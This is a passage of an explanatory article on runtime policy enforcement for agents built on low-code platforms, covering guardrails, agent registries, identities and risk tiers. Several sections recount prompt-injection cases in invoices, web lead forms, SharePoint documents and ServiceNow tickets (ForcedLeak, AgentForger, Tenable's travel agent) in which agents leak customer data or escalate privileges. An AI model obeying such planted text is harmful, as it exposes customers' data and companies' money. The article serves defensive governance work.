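# Enforcing policy in real time on AI agents built with low-code and no-code tools

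## What low-code agents are and why one policy does not reach them all

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools that can look up an order, send an email or change a customer's record. Building one used to take a programmer, but on a low-code platform an employee can do it by filling in forms, connecting blocks on a screen or writing plain instructions, with little or no code. Examples include Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, Zapier and HubSpot Breeze. The employee who builds the agent is called its maker, and may work in sales or accounts and have no training in software or security.

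Companies already have rules about what their staff may do with money and data, and agents now do some of the same work. Enforcing such a rule in real time means checking an action before the agent takes it, and stopping it if the rule forbids it. A guardrail is any mechanism that limits what an agent may read, say or do, and an enforcement point is a place in the path of an action where a guardrail can stop it.

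Suppose a retailer has two rules. The refund rule requires a person's approval for any refund above $100, and the records rule forbids emailing customer records outside the company. Each rule can be written in one line, but it is much harder to enforce them on several hundred agents that different people built on different products, and the difficulty starts within a single agent.

### The parts of an agent

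Microsoft's *Tour your agent in Copilot Studio* lists what a maker fills in: instructions, knowledge, tools, triggers, topics and any other agents this one can call. The instructions describe in ordinary prose what the agent is for and how it should work. Knowledge sources are documents, websites and databases that the agent can search but not alter. The agent acts on the world through tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. Many tools come through a connector, a ready-made link from the platform to another system such as a mailbox or a customer database. A tool call is one request by the agent to use a tool, with the inputs filled in.

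A trigger starts the agent. The trigger is often a message someone types in a chat window, but it can also be a schedule, an incoming email or a database change, with nobody present.

The orchestrator is the part of the platform that uses the language model to decide which tool to call next and with what inputs. Microsoft's guide to generative orchestration says that in Copilot Studio, the orchestrator turns a message or event into an ordered list of steps, called a plan, which the platform then runs. The orchestrator selects tools largely by how well their names and descriptions match the request. The guide warns that it is more likely to choose a translation tool named "TranslateText" than one named "Flow1". The name or description that a maker gives a tool can therefore change which action the agent takes.

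### One refund from message to record

Suppose a customer writes to the retailer's support agent that her lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent has four tools (look up an order, issue a refund, update a customer record, send an email) and a searchable copy of the refund policy.

1. The message arrives. A filter could reject it here if it contained an obvious attack, but the customer has named no amount, so the refund rule has nothing to work on.
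2. The orchestrator draws up a plan: find the order, search the policy, issue the refund, update the record, email a confirmation. A check could reject the plan as a whole. The amount is still missing.
3. The lookup runs and returns a price of $180, and the search returns the policy. A check could have stopped either step. Both only read, but this is how customer data gets into the agent's working material, which matters for the records rule.
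4. The orchestrator proposes a tool call: issue a refund, this order, amount 180. The call has not run yet. Ordinary code can compare 180 with 100 and hold the call until a person approves it.
5. The payment system receives the call. It can still refuse, as it would refuse a clerk who has gone over a limit, provided it applies the right limit to whoever appears to be asking.
6. The money moves and the record changes. From here the company can only notice the mistake and try to reverse it.

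Sending the confirmation email is also a tool call, so the fourth step repeats with a recipient and a text instead of an amount, and the records rule applies there. Copilot Studio also lets a maker intercept the agent's drafted reply just before the customer receives it. The maker can use this to remove something from the wording, but the refund has already gone through by then.

### Scripted and generative agents

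Older low-code agents follow a script. In Copilot Studio, the script is called a topic. Microsoft's *Create and configure agent topics* describes it as a part of a conversation that the maker lays out on a canvas by connecting questions, conditions and actions. An early version of the product compared the user's words with trigger phrases and ran the topic that matched most closely. Microsoft's *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)* contrasts this with the generative mode, in which the model selects topics and actions, mainly by their descriptions, and decides the order in which to run several of them.

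Generative agents are attractive because scripts multiply, overlap and break when a user phrases a question oddly or asks two things at once. But switching to them weakens the pre-publication review that many companies rely on as a safeguard. With a scripted agent, the reviewer can open the canvas, find the block that issues refunds and trace every line leading to it. If all those lines pass through an approval step for amounts over $100, the agent can't issue a larger refund without approval, whatever the user says.

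A generative agent has no such drawing to inspect. At each step, the support agent above can use one of its four tools or the policy search. With repeats allowed, plans of up to five steps come to 3,905 different sequences, even before counting the inputs the model might supply. A tester can try some requests and look at the resulting plans, which gives evidence about those requests. Review can still establish limits on what the agent can do. For example, it cannot email anybody without an email tool or another tool that can send data out.

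An agent can be part scripted and part generative, and Microsoft's guide recommends this mix. It tells makers to put payments, deletions and other irreversible actions in a fixed flow that the planner either cannot reach or can run only after a confirmation. For medium-risk work, it suggests letting the agent proceed up to a value limit and escalate anything above it. It reserves free planning for lookups and simple requests. A careful maker could build the refund rule correctly this way in an afternoon, but it would cover only that one agent.

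### Why an instruction is not a barrier

The quicker option is to type "never refund more than $100 without a manager's approval" into the agent's instructions. The model then generates its next tool call from that rule, the customer's message, the policy document and the results of earlier steps. The call usually follows the rule, but the platform doesn't check whether it does, so a refund that breaks the rule still goes out.

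Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, uses the same $100 threshold in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*. He says a rule that exists only in the prompt "remains an instruction". He compares relying on it to trusting a partner company's system always to send perfectly formed data, a kind of trust that engineers who connect business systems gave up decades ago.

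An outsider can also write text that competes with the maker's instructions. In prompt injection, the outsider places text in a message, document or web page that an agent reads, to make the agent do what the outsider wants. Microsoft's security researchers describe a finance agent that processes every email sent to an invoice address. Its instructions confine it to invoices and simple finance questions. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden directions to search the agent's knowledge for sensitive material and mail it back, and the orchestrator may add both steps to its plan. The agent has permission to use every tool in that plan. The scenario is hypothetical, and Microsoft uses it to explain its own product, which checks calls before they run, but the attack needs only an ordinary setup: an agent that accepts outside email, has access to valuable information and can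 send email.

Models are getting better at following instructions, but if a model kept to the refund instruction 999 times in 1,000, a company whose agents handled 20,000 large refunds a month would still pay about 20 of them without approval. An attacker who can try repeatedly will look for those cases. Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that seldom proposes a forbidden refund leaves the check with less to stop. Microsoft's guide is inconsistent on this point. It describes the orchestrator as keeping each step within policy, for example by seeking approval for sensitive actions, but it also gives makers the safer advice not to leave every decision to the AI and to fix in advance anything that must happen exactly as specified.

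### What the platforms leave to their customers

Much depends on what a platform does by default and what it expects of the maker. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of 31 December 2025, including 13 enterprise platforms. They used public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so a gap in their tables means they found no published information, and a safeguard may still exist.

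They rated autonomy on a five-level scale, from a user who directs every step to a user who only observes. On the enterprise platforms, people pay the closest attention during design, before the agent can do any harm. Design sits at the bottom of the scale because a person picks the triggers, actions and guardrails, often on a canvas. The finished agents often run at levels three to five. On six of the platforms, including Copilot Studio and n8n, an event such as a new email can start an agent that then completes its task without human involvement.

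Customers mostly have to assemble guardrails themselves. Seven of the 13 platforms describe options for setting up guardrails but document no sandbox or other containment. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections. On some enterprise platforms, the only ways to stop an agent are to halt all agents or withdraw the deployment.

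In HubSpot Breeze, the Index's case study for this group, an approval rule may not cover everything an agent does. A maker creates a Breeze agent by filling in fields in a prepared prompt, and decides then whether its actions need approval. By default they do, but agents that start automatically can run in background workflows without approval. If the retailer had built its refund agent on such a platform, a manager might confirm each refund that an employee requests in person, while refunds triggered by an incoming complaint were issued without anyone approving them.

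Breeze limits its agents through tool permissions and user roles rather than by inspecting content. Staufer and colleagues regard this as a natural sandbox because the tools mostly reach internal databases, and it will be enough for many agents. It does little to enforce the records rule, because a role can grant or withhold the email tool but cannot allow delivery notices while blocking customer lists.

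Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product of platform and customer. The platform cannot anticipate every use, the customer cannot inspect the model, and the customer is responsible for guardrails specific to the agent. Within the customer's organisation, that responsibility falls to the maker unless someone arranges otherwise.

### Many makers, several platforms

Makers rarely set out to build something that needs governing. TechTarget's *Citizen developers need a sandbox, not a blank check* describes how an automation usually starts as one person's helper, then a team adopts it, it touches shared data, and eventually a real process depends on it while nobody clearly owns it. Nobody submits a new system for approval at any of these stages.

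Permissions add a less visible problem. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports on data the security company Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent works through the access of the employee who set it up. An agent built by a sales manager can reach whatever the manager can reach, and may keep that access after the manager changes jobs. The logs then record the agent's actions under the employee's name. Microsoft's questions-and-answers page on generative orchestration describes a strict form of this arrangement in Copilot Studio, where agents with event triggers, and the tools they call in response, use only the maker's credentials.

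This is a problem for the refund rule. Suppose a finance manager who may approve refunds up to $5,000 builds an agent that answers complaints by email. The agent's refund requests carry the manager's authority no matter who sends the complaint, so the payment system's own limit allows a $180 refund that the manager never approved.

Companies also spread their agents across products. Microsoft (2026), announcing additions to Agent 365, its central registry of agents, gives the example of a company whose salespeople use Agentforce, while its data specialists use Databricks Genie and its programmers use Amazon Bedrock. Administrators may then face a separate console and list of agents for each product. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports survey data in which the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms, partly because companies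 do not want to rely on a single vendor's security and permissions. A company with three platforms has to write the refund rule three times. The rule might be a condition on a canvas in one product, an approval setting in another, and an optional module in a third. When finance lowers the threshold to $75, someone has to find and change every copy. Basu says that as a company goes from ten agents to a thousand, the first thing it loses is confidence that the same rules govern changes to its records everywhere.

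Published counts of these agents measure different things. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. The figure covers agents made in Copilot Studio or Microsoft's Agent Builder that were in production and had at least one user interaction or automatic run during the last 28 days of November 2025. A company counts if it has one agent that was used once, so the figure measures how widely the tools have spread rather than how many agents exist. Reworked (2025) reports Microsoft's October 2025 claim that customers had built over 3 million agents with SharePoint and Copilot Studio. Microsoft's newer total, more than 50 million agents registered in Agent 365 between May and November 2026, includes other companies' platforms and is not limited to low-code tools, so the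 two totals do not show a trend.

Counts for individual organisations vary just as much. VentureBeat reports that Microsoft can see more than 500,000 agents of all kinds in its own corporate environment. Among the organisations in Nudge Security's data that had any agents, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026) covers a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, commissioned by the AI platform company Dataiku, in which 9% said that their companies operate more than 500. Nudge Security counted what its software detected at its own customers, whereas the survey relied on executives' answers, and both firms have products to sell in this market. Probably only a minority of large companies have the thousands of agents that vendors like to talk about. But fragmentation starts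 well before a company has thousands of agents, since more than half of the organisations with agents in Nudge Security's data already had them on two or more platforms. In Dataiku's survey, only 10% of the officers said that they could reliably identify and contain a misbehaving agent across their systems within one to two hours.

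## How agents built by employees break policy

An agent that pays out $180 without approval may have more permissions than it needs, be using someone else's login, or have followed instructions in text from a stranger. Each cause needs its own control. A filter for hostile text, for example, doesn't limit who can reach an agent that its maker has opened to the whole internet.

Most public evidence comes from security researchers, often employed by companies that sell protection, who attack agents they have set up themselves. Their demonstrations show what an attacker can make an agent do, but not how often this happens. Many also involve several causes. For example, hostile text may trigger a violation while loose permissions determine how far it goes.

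### Too much access and too many users

The security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and gave it data on fictional customers. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports that a simple prompt injection made the agent leak credit card details and book a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that the agent exposed several customers' records, and lists overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions among the causes.

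A customer changing a booking needs the agent to read one record and perhaps change its date. This agent could also read other people's records and edit the price. The same hostile text could not have changed the price if the agent's tools had been unable to edit it. The demonstration used dummy data. Petri lists remedies such as tighter access controls and separating sensitive data, which the organization that deploys the agent has to apply.

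A maker can also give too many people access to an agent. Microsoft (2026) describes ten misconfigurations it sees in real low-code deployments, starting with an imagined help desk agent. A member of the support team connects the agent to an internal database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to tools, then turns off authentication because only colleagues are supposed to use the agent. Now anyone with the link can query the database through it. Microsoft says such agents exist in real environments, and that security teams rarely get a signal when someone creates one.

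Microsoft's January 2026 post on runtime protection includes a public version of this mistake, one of three scenarios Microsoft constructed based on observed and emerging attack techniques. A company puts a support chatbot on its website, open to everyone, with customer information among its knowledge sources. An attacker questions the chatbot to learn what it can reach and then extracts the contents. In Microsoft's account, its Defender security product detects the probing and blocks the tool calls that follow. The company could have avoided the problem by keeping customer information out of a public chatbot.

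Some makers give an agent a general web-request tool even when a ready-made connector exists, perhaps because they copied a sample or wanted flexibility while testing. Microsoft warns that such requests often bypass the connector's identity and validation controls. So even if an administrator restricts the email connector to enforce the records rule, an agent could still send mail by calling the mail service directly.

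Copilot Studio warns makers during design and again at publication if they turn off authentication, but it leaves the decision to them. Administrators have stronger controls. They can forbid unauthenticated agents across the company, limit how many people a maker may share an agent with, and confine web requests to development environments.

### Lending out the maker's login

An agent that uses its maker's login can also break policy while serving only its intended users. Microsoft's documentation warns that these users may retrieve data or perform actions that only the maker's account allows, as happens with the complaint agent the finance manager built.

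Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, found an extreme case in OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents, which employees can build on a no-code canvas. According to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026), one phishing link could create an agent inside the victim's company with its approval prompts switched off. The agent then followed the attacker's instructions using the employee's access. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* explains that no new consent request appeared because the employee had already authorised the connections to email and other applications. Zenity demonstrated the attack and reported it to OpenAI, which had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026.

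Zenity also found that the builder's preview mode ran the new agent on the employee's real accounts. An agent can thus act while its maker is still testing it, so a company that reviews agents only at publication may be too late.

Microsoft has added controls on shared logins in stages. PUPUWEB's *MC1168268 Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2025), a copy of a notice to administrators, gives 30 October 2025 as the release date of a setting that makes agents use the end user's credentials. The setting is off by default. Even when it is off, Copilot Studio normally sets tools to use the end user's credentials at first, but a maker can change this after a warning.

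When an administrator turns the setting on, every tool of every agent in that environment (a workspace with its own data and policies) switches to the user's login. Agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event then fail, because nobody is there to sign in. The setting suits an assistant that staff consult during the day, but it cannot enforce the refund rule where enforcement is most needed, in an agent that answers complaint emails overnight.

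A newer feature stops makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as the maker's credentials. A Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio scheduled the feature's public preview for 24 July 2026. According to Microsoft's roadmap entry, *RM566873* (2026), the checks run when an agent is published or shared, so that makers can keep building until then.

Some makers paste a password or access key into an agent's logic. The company's schedule for replacing secrets doesn't cover that copy, and anyone who can read the agent's definition may be able to take it.

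### Instructions from an outsider

Prompt injection lets people with no account at the company use an agent's permissions. Several of the best-documented cases involve web forms, because a form accepts text from anyone and an agent may later read it.

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature collects sales enquiries. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security found a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, affecting every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. An attacker could have used prompt injection to extract data from the customer database. Noma reported the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce responded by enforcing its list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

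This closed one way out for the data, but researchers found others. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Agentforce treated text in a public lead form as trusted instructions and returned customer data by email. In September, Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026) reported further weaknesses, called SalesBleed, that could let data leave through DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. Patching one way out doesn't stop an agent with access to customer data from reading text written by strangers.

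Copilot Studio had a similar flaw. Text entered in a SharePoint form could make an agent use its connected actions to send customer data to an attacker's email address. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits Capsule Security with discovering this flaw and the lead-form flaw in Agentforce. Both vendors issued patches. STAR Labs' record of the Copilot Studio flaw, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), lists it as not exploited. TechTarget reports that Salesforce also emphasised configurations in which a person approves the agent's actions.

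Attackers can use email as well as forms. Another of the three scenarios in Microsoft's post involves a finance agent that follows malicious instructions in an invoice, and Zenity had already demonstrated a similar attack. In July 2025, it built a replica of a Copilot Studio agent that the consultancy McKinsey had created and sent it a malicious email, and the agent replied with customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's report sobering, although its author is generally suspicious of security researchers' claims.

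In Microsoft's remaining scenario, the attacker is an employee. An agent summarises documents in SharePoint and emails action items to the people concerned. The employee adds hidden instructions to a document they are allowed to edit. When the agent processes the document, it also reads a file of transactions that the employee cannot open, and tries to email the contents to an outside address. Defender blocks the email. In the invoice scenario, Defender acts one step earlier and blocks the search for sensitive material. Blocking the email still prevents the leak, but by then the agent has read the file and could pass on its contents through any other tool it has.

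Capsule warns about agents that, like the finance agent, combine sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent lacks any one of these, an outsider cannot use it to extract data in this way. The retailer's support agent has all three, and it needs to read customers' messages and look up their records, so the records rule has to restrict what it sends. Restricting what it sends does not enforce the refund rule, because an outsider can also send a message asking for money, and the agent can pay it without emailing anybody.

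### An ordinary request misread

An agent can also break a rule when nobody is attacking it and its permissions are correct. In a post about the main security risks of agents, Microsoft says a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve. It attributes this to unclear boundaries, broad permissions and loosely governed tools.

Named cases of agents on low-code platforms misreading a request are hard to find. Security companies publish reports of attacks, and a retailer has little reason to announce that its agent misunderstood a customer, so the shortage of reports is weak evidence that misreadings are rare.

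Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her $180 for a lamp advertised at $150, and asks the shop to fix the error. The shop owes her $30, but the agent refunds the full $180. The refund rule catches this because the amount is above $100. If the shop had charged her $90 for a lamp advertised at $80, the agent would have refunded $90 instead of $10, and the rule would have allowed it. A limit on the amount keeps each such loss small, but it doesn't check whether the refund is correct.

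An agent can break the records rule in the same way. A salesperson asks an agent to send the customer list to Dana, a colleague, but the agent picks a Dana who works for a supplier. The salesperson was entitled to make the request, and the error becomes visible only when the orchestrator fills in the recipient's address.

A vendor cannot patch misreading the way it can patch a flaw in a form, but better instructions make such errors less likely. Microsoft's list of ten misconfigurations includes generative agents that makers publish without instructions, which leaves the orchestrator with little guidance beyond the request itself. Microsoft offers a query that finds these agents and recommends training their makers.

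### Two agents that each follow the rules

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when one cannot finish a task alone. Aaron Costello, then head of software-service security research at the security company AppOmni, showed how this can bypass the limits on an ordinary user's permissions. The Hacker News (2025) reported his findings that November.

In Costello's test, the ordinary user could create support tickets but could not read other people's. The user planted text in a ticket, and an administrator later asked an agent built to read and summarise tickets to categorise it. That agent recruited a second agent that could edit records, and the contents of a confidential ticket ended up in the user's own ticket. In other tests, the agents could give administrator rights to a malicious user or email records outside the organisation. AppOmni says that ServiceNow's protection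 against prompt injection was on throughout.

Both agents had the administrator's privileges, because a Now Assist agent normally runs with the access of whoever starts the interaction. They could also communicate by default, because the platform groups agents that share a channel into a team and makes each one discoverable when its maker publishes it. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended these behaviours, and updated its documentation. Customers who don't want them have to change the settings.

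AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, advises customers to require a person to confirm before a tool changes records or sends email. It also recommends small teams of agents, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot call on another that has powerful tools. ServiceNow has a system setting, off by default, that makes an agent with even one autonomous tool run all its tools without confirmation.

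Two agents that each comply with a rule can break it together, even without an attacker. Suppose one of the retailer's agents reads customer records and answers questions from staff, while another emails outside partners and has no access to records. A reviewer who checks each agent separately against the records rule will approve both. But if the first agent can pass text to the second, an employee who asks for "a summary of our best customers for the agency" may cause the second to leak customer data to the agency.

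Copilot Studio has a comparable feature, Connected Agents. eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* says that the feature is on by default and that organisations have limited visibility into what agents pass to each other. The article recommends disabling it on agents with sensitive knowledge or business-critical capabilities.

### When a company can first stop each cause

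A maker's choices can be inspected before an agent runs, but a hostile message or a misreading arises only while it is running. The last column of the table covers the payment system, mail server or database that finally receives the request.

| Cause | Earliest moment | What can stop it then | Can the receiving system still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has more access than its job requires | At building | A policy that withholds the tool or narrows what it can do | Yes, if it gives the agent's account tighter limits |
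| The maker opens the agent to too many people | At publication | A sharing limit or a ban on agents without sign-in | Only if it can identify the person using the agent |
| The agent lends out its maker's login | At building; at the tool call for agents that start automatically | A ban on maker credentials; for automatic agents, a check on the action itself | Rarely, because the request looks like the maker's own |
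| Prompt injection redirects the agent | At the tool call | A check on the action, its inputs and its destination | Only if the action exceeds the account's permissions |
| The model misreads an ordinary request | At the tool call | A check on the amount or recipient, or a person's approval | Only if the mistake exceeds a limit |
| Two agents combine their powers | At publication | Separate teams and no automatic discovery between agents | Rarely, if each request is within the account's permissions |

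## Listing the agents and giving each an owner, an identity and a risk level

To enforce policy on its agents, an organisation first needs an agent registry, a central list of the agents with their owners, permissions and tools. It also needs a way to tell each agent apart from people. A ban on maker credentials has no effect on an agent in a product that the administrators don't know the company uses. If an agent signs in as the finance manager, a payment system can't set a lower limit for the agent, because the two look the same.

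### Finding the agents

The easiest place to look for agents is the platform's own inventory. Microsoft automatically adds agents built in Copilot Studio, Agent Builder and Foundry (its platform for programmers) to Agent 365, and its admin centre shows who created each shared agent and when. An inventory like this covers only one vendor's products, so it doesn't show if the marketing team has started using another vendor's.

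When an employee lets an outside product read a company mailbox, the sign-in and consent records in the company's identity system normally show which product got access and who agreed to it. But they don't list each agent built with that product. An employee who has connected an agent builder to email once can build ten agents on that single consent, and Zenity's rogue ChatGPT agent got its access the same way. A maker who pastes an access key into an agent's logic may leave no consent record.

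Network monitoring looks for traffic to AI services. Techzine's *Microsoft secures AI agents with Defender, Entra, and Purview* reports that Microsoft made a network detector for unmanaged AI use available from 31 March 2026. This kind of monitoring may detect an employee opening an unapproved agent builder. The finished agent is harder to detect because it usually runs on the vendor's servers and exchanges data with other cloud services without that data passing through the company's network.

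Microsoft's device monitoring started in May 2026 with one locally installed agent, OpenClaw, on Windows computers. By June, the registry supported more than 20 types of local agents, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models*. UA.News' *Microsoft unveils Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents*, relaying a TechCrunch report, put the figure at up to 60 in October. The named examples are mostly programs such as Claude Code and Codex that run on an employee's machine, so the increase is weak evidence of how many low-code agents a company can find.

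These methods work best together. If a product appears in the consent records or network logs but nobody has connected it to the registry, an administrator should find out who uses it and get its inventory.

### How Agent 365 builds its list

Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026, at $15 per user per month when bought on its own. On the same day, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a synchronisation feature that copies details of agents on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud into the registry. By June, Microsoft's documentation also listed Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie.

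An administrator connects a platform by choosing it, selecting a region, entering credentials and saving the connection. In the June version, the administrator then pressed a button to synchronise the agents, and Microsoft promised scheduled runs in a later release. An agent built after one run would be missing from the registry until the next, and agents in a region or account that nobody had connected would also be missing. The registry shows the date of the last run, which is worth checking before treating the list as complete.

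The connection needs protecting. For Amazon Bedrock, the June instructions specified a key that could run and delete agents as well as list them, and for Databricks they specified an account with administrator access to the workspace. Anyone who stole these credentials could do far more than read an inventory. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced a way to connect supported platforms without storing long-lived secrets that could be stolen or need replacing. It also announced a wizard for setting up connections.

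The registry shows where each connected agent was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, it also shows what users asked the agent to do, what the agent did and whether it succeeded.

### An owner and a separate identity

The person who created an agent is often the wrong person to be responsible for it. For example, someone in accounts who has since changed jobs may have built the retailer's support agent. Its owner should be someone with authority over refunds, such as the head of customer service, who can decide whether the agent still needs its tools and can transfer it to a new owner or retire it. Microsoft's admin centre flags agents that have no owner, and a company can remove a flagged agent's access if nobody claims it within, say, two weeks.

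Microsoft's Agent 365 discovers and lists agents, while a separate product, Entra Agent ID, gives each one an identity with permissions, a responsible person and workflows that end its access when it no longer needs it. An agent can use this identity to act under its own permissions or, with delegated access, on behalf of a user and within that user's permissions.

If the finance manager's complaint agent had its own identity, it could have a $100 limit instead of her $5,000 one, and the payment system would refuse the $180 refund whatever the orchestrator proposed. The log would show which refunds the agent made, so an auditor could separate them from hers. An administrator could also suspend the agent if it misbehaved, without locking the manager out.

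Delegated access is still the better choice for a daytime staff assistant, because each employee can get only what they could have opened themselves. An agent with its own access gives the same permissions to everyone who can use it. If a help desk agent can read every ticket, for example, an employee may be able to ask it for a colleague's ticket. An agent's own account therefore needs narrow permissions.

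At Ignite, Microsoft said that connected agents now receive an Entra identity automatically. Microsoft is rolling out the preview across eleven outside platforms, including Agentforce, ServiceNow, Databricks and OpenAI, and is due to finish in December. An identity restricts an agent only if the system receiving the agent's request checks that identity. An Agentforce agent may update a Salesforce record entirely inside Salesforce, so revoking its Entra identity might not stop the update. An administrator can check by revoking a test agent's identity and asking the agent to change a dummy record.

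### What an administrator can stop from the registry

The registry has a block button, but its effect depends on where the agent came from. Microsoft says blocking restricts access to an agent across the organisation. The blog post *Microsoft Agent 365* (2026), which restates Microsoft's documentation, lists narrower effects for some types of agent. Microsoft's notice to administrators introducing the control for SharePoint agents, *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*, said that a blocked agent would remain available in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams.

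| Where the agent was built | How it gets on the list | What the registry or its linked tools can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, Agent Builder | Automatically | Its use in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Teams, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 applications |
| Microsoft Foundry | Automatically | Its use in Copilot Chat only |
| SharePoint | When someone uses it in Copilot Chat | Its use in Copilot Chat only |
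| Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud | After an administrator connects the platform | The whole agent, by deleting it, where the platform supports this |
| OpenClaw on a Windows computer | When device monitoring finds it | The common ways of running it |

Most of these blocks remove an agent from the places where employees open it. An agent triggered by incoming email runs without anyone opening it, so an administrator should test whether blocking it also stops the trigger. If it doesn't, the administrator has to remove the agent's permissions or disconnect it from the mailbox. The same applies to a chatbot on the company's public website, which customers reach without any Microsoft 365 application.

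Microsoft first let administrators delete agents on outside platforms, and has said it will later let them start and stop those agents. Deletion is a poor emergency control because it may destroy the configuration an investigator needs, and because an administrator will hesitate to delete an agent that other departments rely on.

Coverage also varies between Microsoft's own products. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced that agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Gemini, Google Vertex AI and Anthropic Claude would appear in the Defender security product's inventory, with risk assessments and recommendations. That list omits Agentforce, one of the eleven platforms whose agents receive an identity. Agents also keep running until somebody acts on the recommendations.

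Salesforce's MuleSoft Agent Fabric uses separate components to list agents and enforce policy. Its registry catalogues agents and tools, including those from other vendors. Its policies take effect at a gateway, a server through which a company routes tool calls to check and log them. The gateway can stop only the calls that pass through it, so listing an agent in the registry doesn't restrict calls the agent sends straight to a payment system.

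### Sorting agents into three levels

Checking every agent equally closely would waste effort on harmless ones and encourage makers to avoid the official platforms. A company can sort its agents by asking what data each one reads, what actions it can take, who can use it and what starts it. One workable procedure is to apply these rules in order and stop at the first that fits:

1. The level is high if the agent can pay money, delete records or send anything outside the company, and it also reads confidential data, takes requests from outsiders or starts without an employee asking.
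2. The level is high if outsiders can question the agent and it reads confidential data, because its replies can carry the data out.
3. The level is low if the agent reads only what all its users may already open, can do nothing except reply to the person who asked, serves only employees and runs only at their request.
4. Any other agent is medium.

Suppose the retailer has a handbook agent for staff, a notes agent for its sales team and the support agent that handles refunds.

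| | Handbook agent | Sales notes agent | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read | Staff handbook, open to every employee | Customer records | Orders, customer records and the refund policy |
| Actions possible | Replies to the person asking | Adds notes to customer records | Issues refunds, changes records, sends email |
| Who can use it | Employees | Sales staff | Anyone who writes to the shop |
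| What starts it | An employee's question | A salesperson's request | An incoming message |
| Level | Low | Medium | High |

The sales notes agent would move to the high level if its maker added an email tool that can reach outside addresses, because it could then break the records rule by reading customer records and sending them out. A system that added up points might rate the agent too low, because safe answers about the audience and the trigger would offset the dangerous combination of data and email.

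The company should base its answers on the agent's tools and connections, not its instructions. Microsoft's registry shows the capabilities, data sources and custom actions of Copilot agents, and the owner can fill in the rest. A tool that makes general web requests counts as a way to send data outside the company. If nobody knows an answer, the company should assume the riskier one. When one agent can call another, as with the retailer's agent that reads records and its agent that sends email, the company should answer the questions for the two together.

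A risk level describes what an agent could do, so it needs reviewing whenever the agent's tools, data, users or trigger change. It differs from the continuously updated risk view that Microsoft moved to preview in November, which may change even when the agent's configuration stays the same.

### Attaching rules to a whole level

Risk levels are most useful when an administrator can set the rules for each level once. Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's Power Platform, where every agent belongs to an environment. Administrators can group environments and publish rules to the whole group. The retailer could create one group for each risk level. In the low-risk group, makers could build freely, but a data policy would block the payment connector and the general web-request tool. In the high-risk group, only trained makers could build, and every agent would need a named owner and could not use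 its maker's credentials.

With this arrangement, a maker in the low-risk group who wants an agent to issue refunds can't use the payment tool and has to ask for a place in the high-risk group. The request prompts a review before the agent can pay anyone. The strictest limits should apply to the default environment, where employees can usually start building without asking permission.

The groups cover only what makers build on Power Platform. For agents built elsewhere, Entra has a partial equivalent called a blueprint, a template from which administrators create many agent identities. Microsoft says blueprints allow consistent security policies across many agents. It also says agents from outside platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and n8n can have Entra identities. A company could keep a blueprint for each risk level and deny every agent at the low-risk level access to the customer database.

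Such a policy determines which systems an agent may access. The support agent needs both the payment system and the mail server, and its access is the same whether it refunds $80 or $180.

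## Writing a rule that can be decided from one tool call

To enforce the refund rule, the retailer must check each tool call against a fixed rule, meaning one that ordinary code evaluates and that always gives the same answer for the same facts. "Refunds above $100 need a person's approval" isn't a fixed rule yet, because it doesn't specify the tool, the currency, or whether two $90 payments for one lamp count as one refund or two.

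### A decision with three results

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that runs agents and decides whether each tool call they propose may go ahead. They write the decision as a function:

```
D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, ask, deny}
```

"Ask" (the paper's word is "prompt") means that the call waits for a person's approval. The function D takes four things:

- T is the set of tools. D receives one of them, such as the tool that issues refunds.
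- A is the set of possible inputs to a tool, here an order number and an amount.
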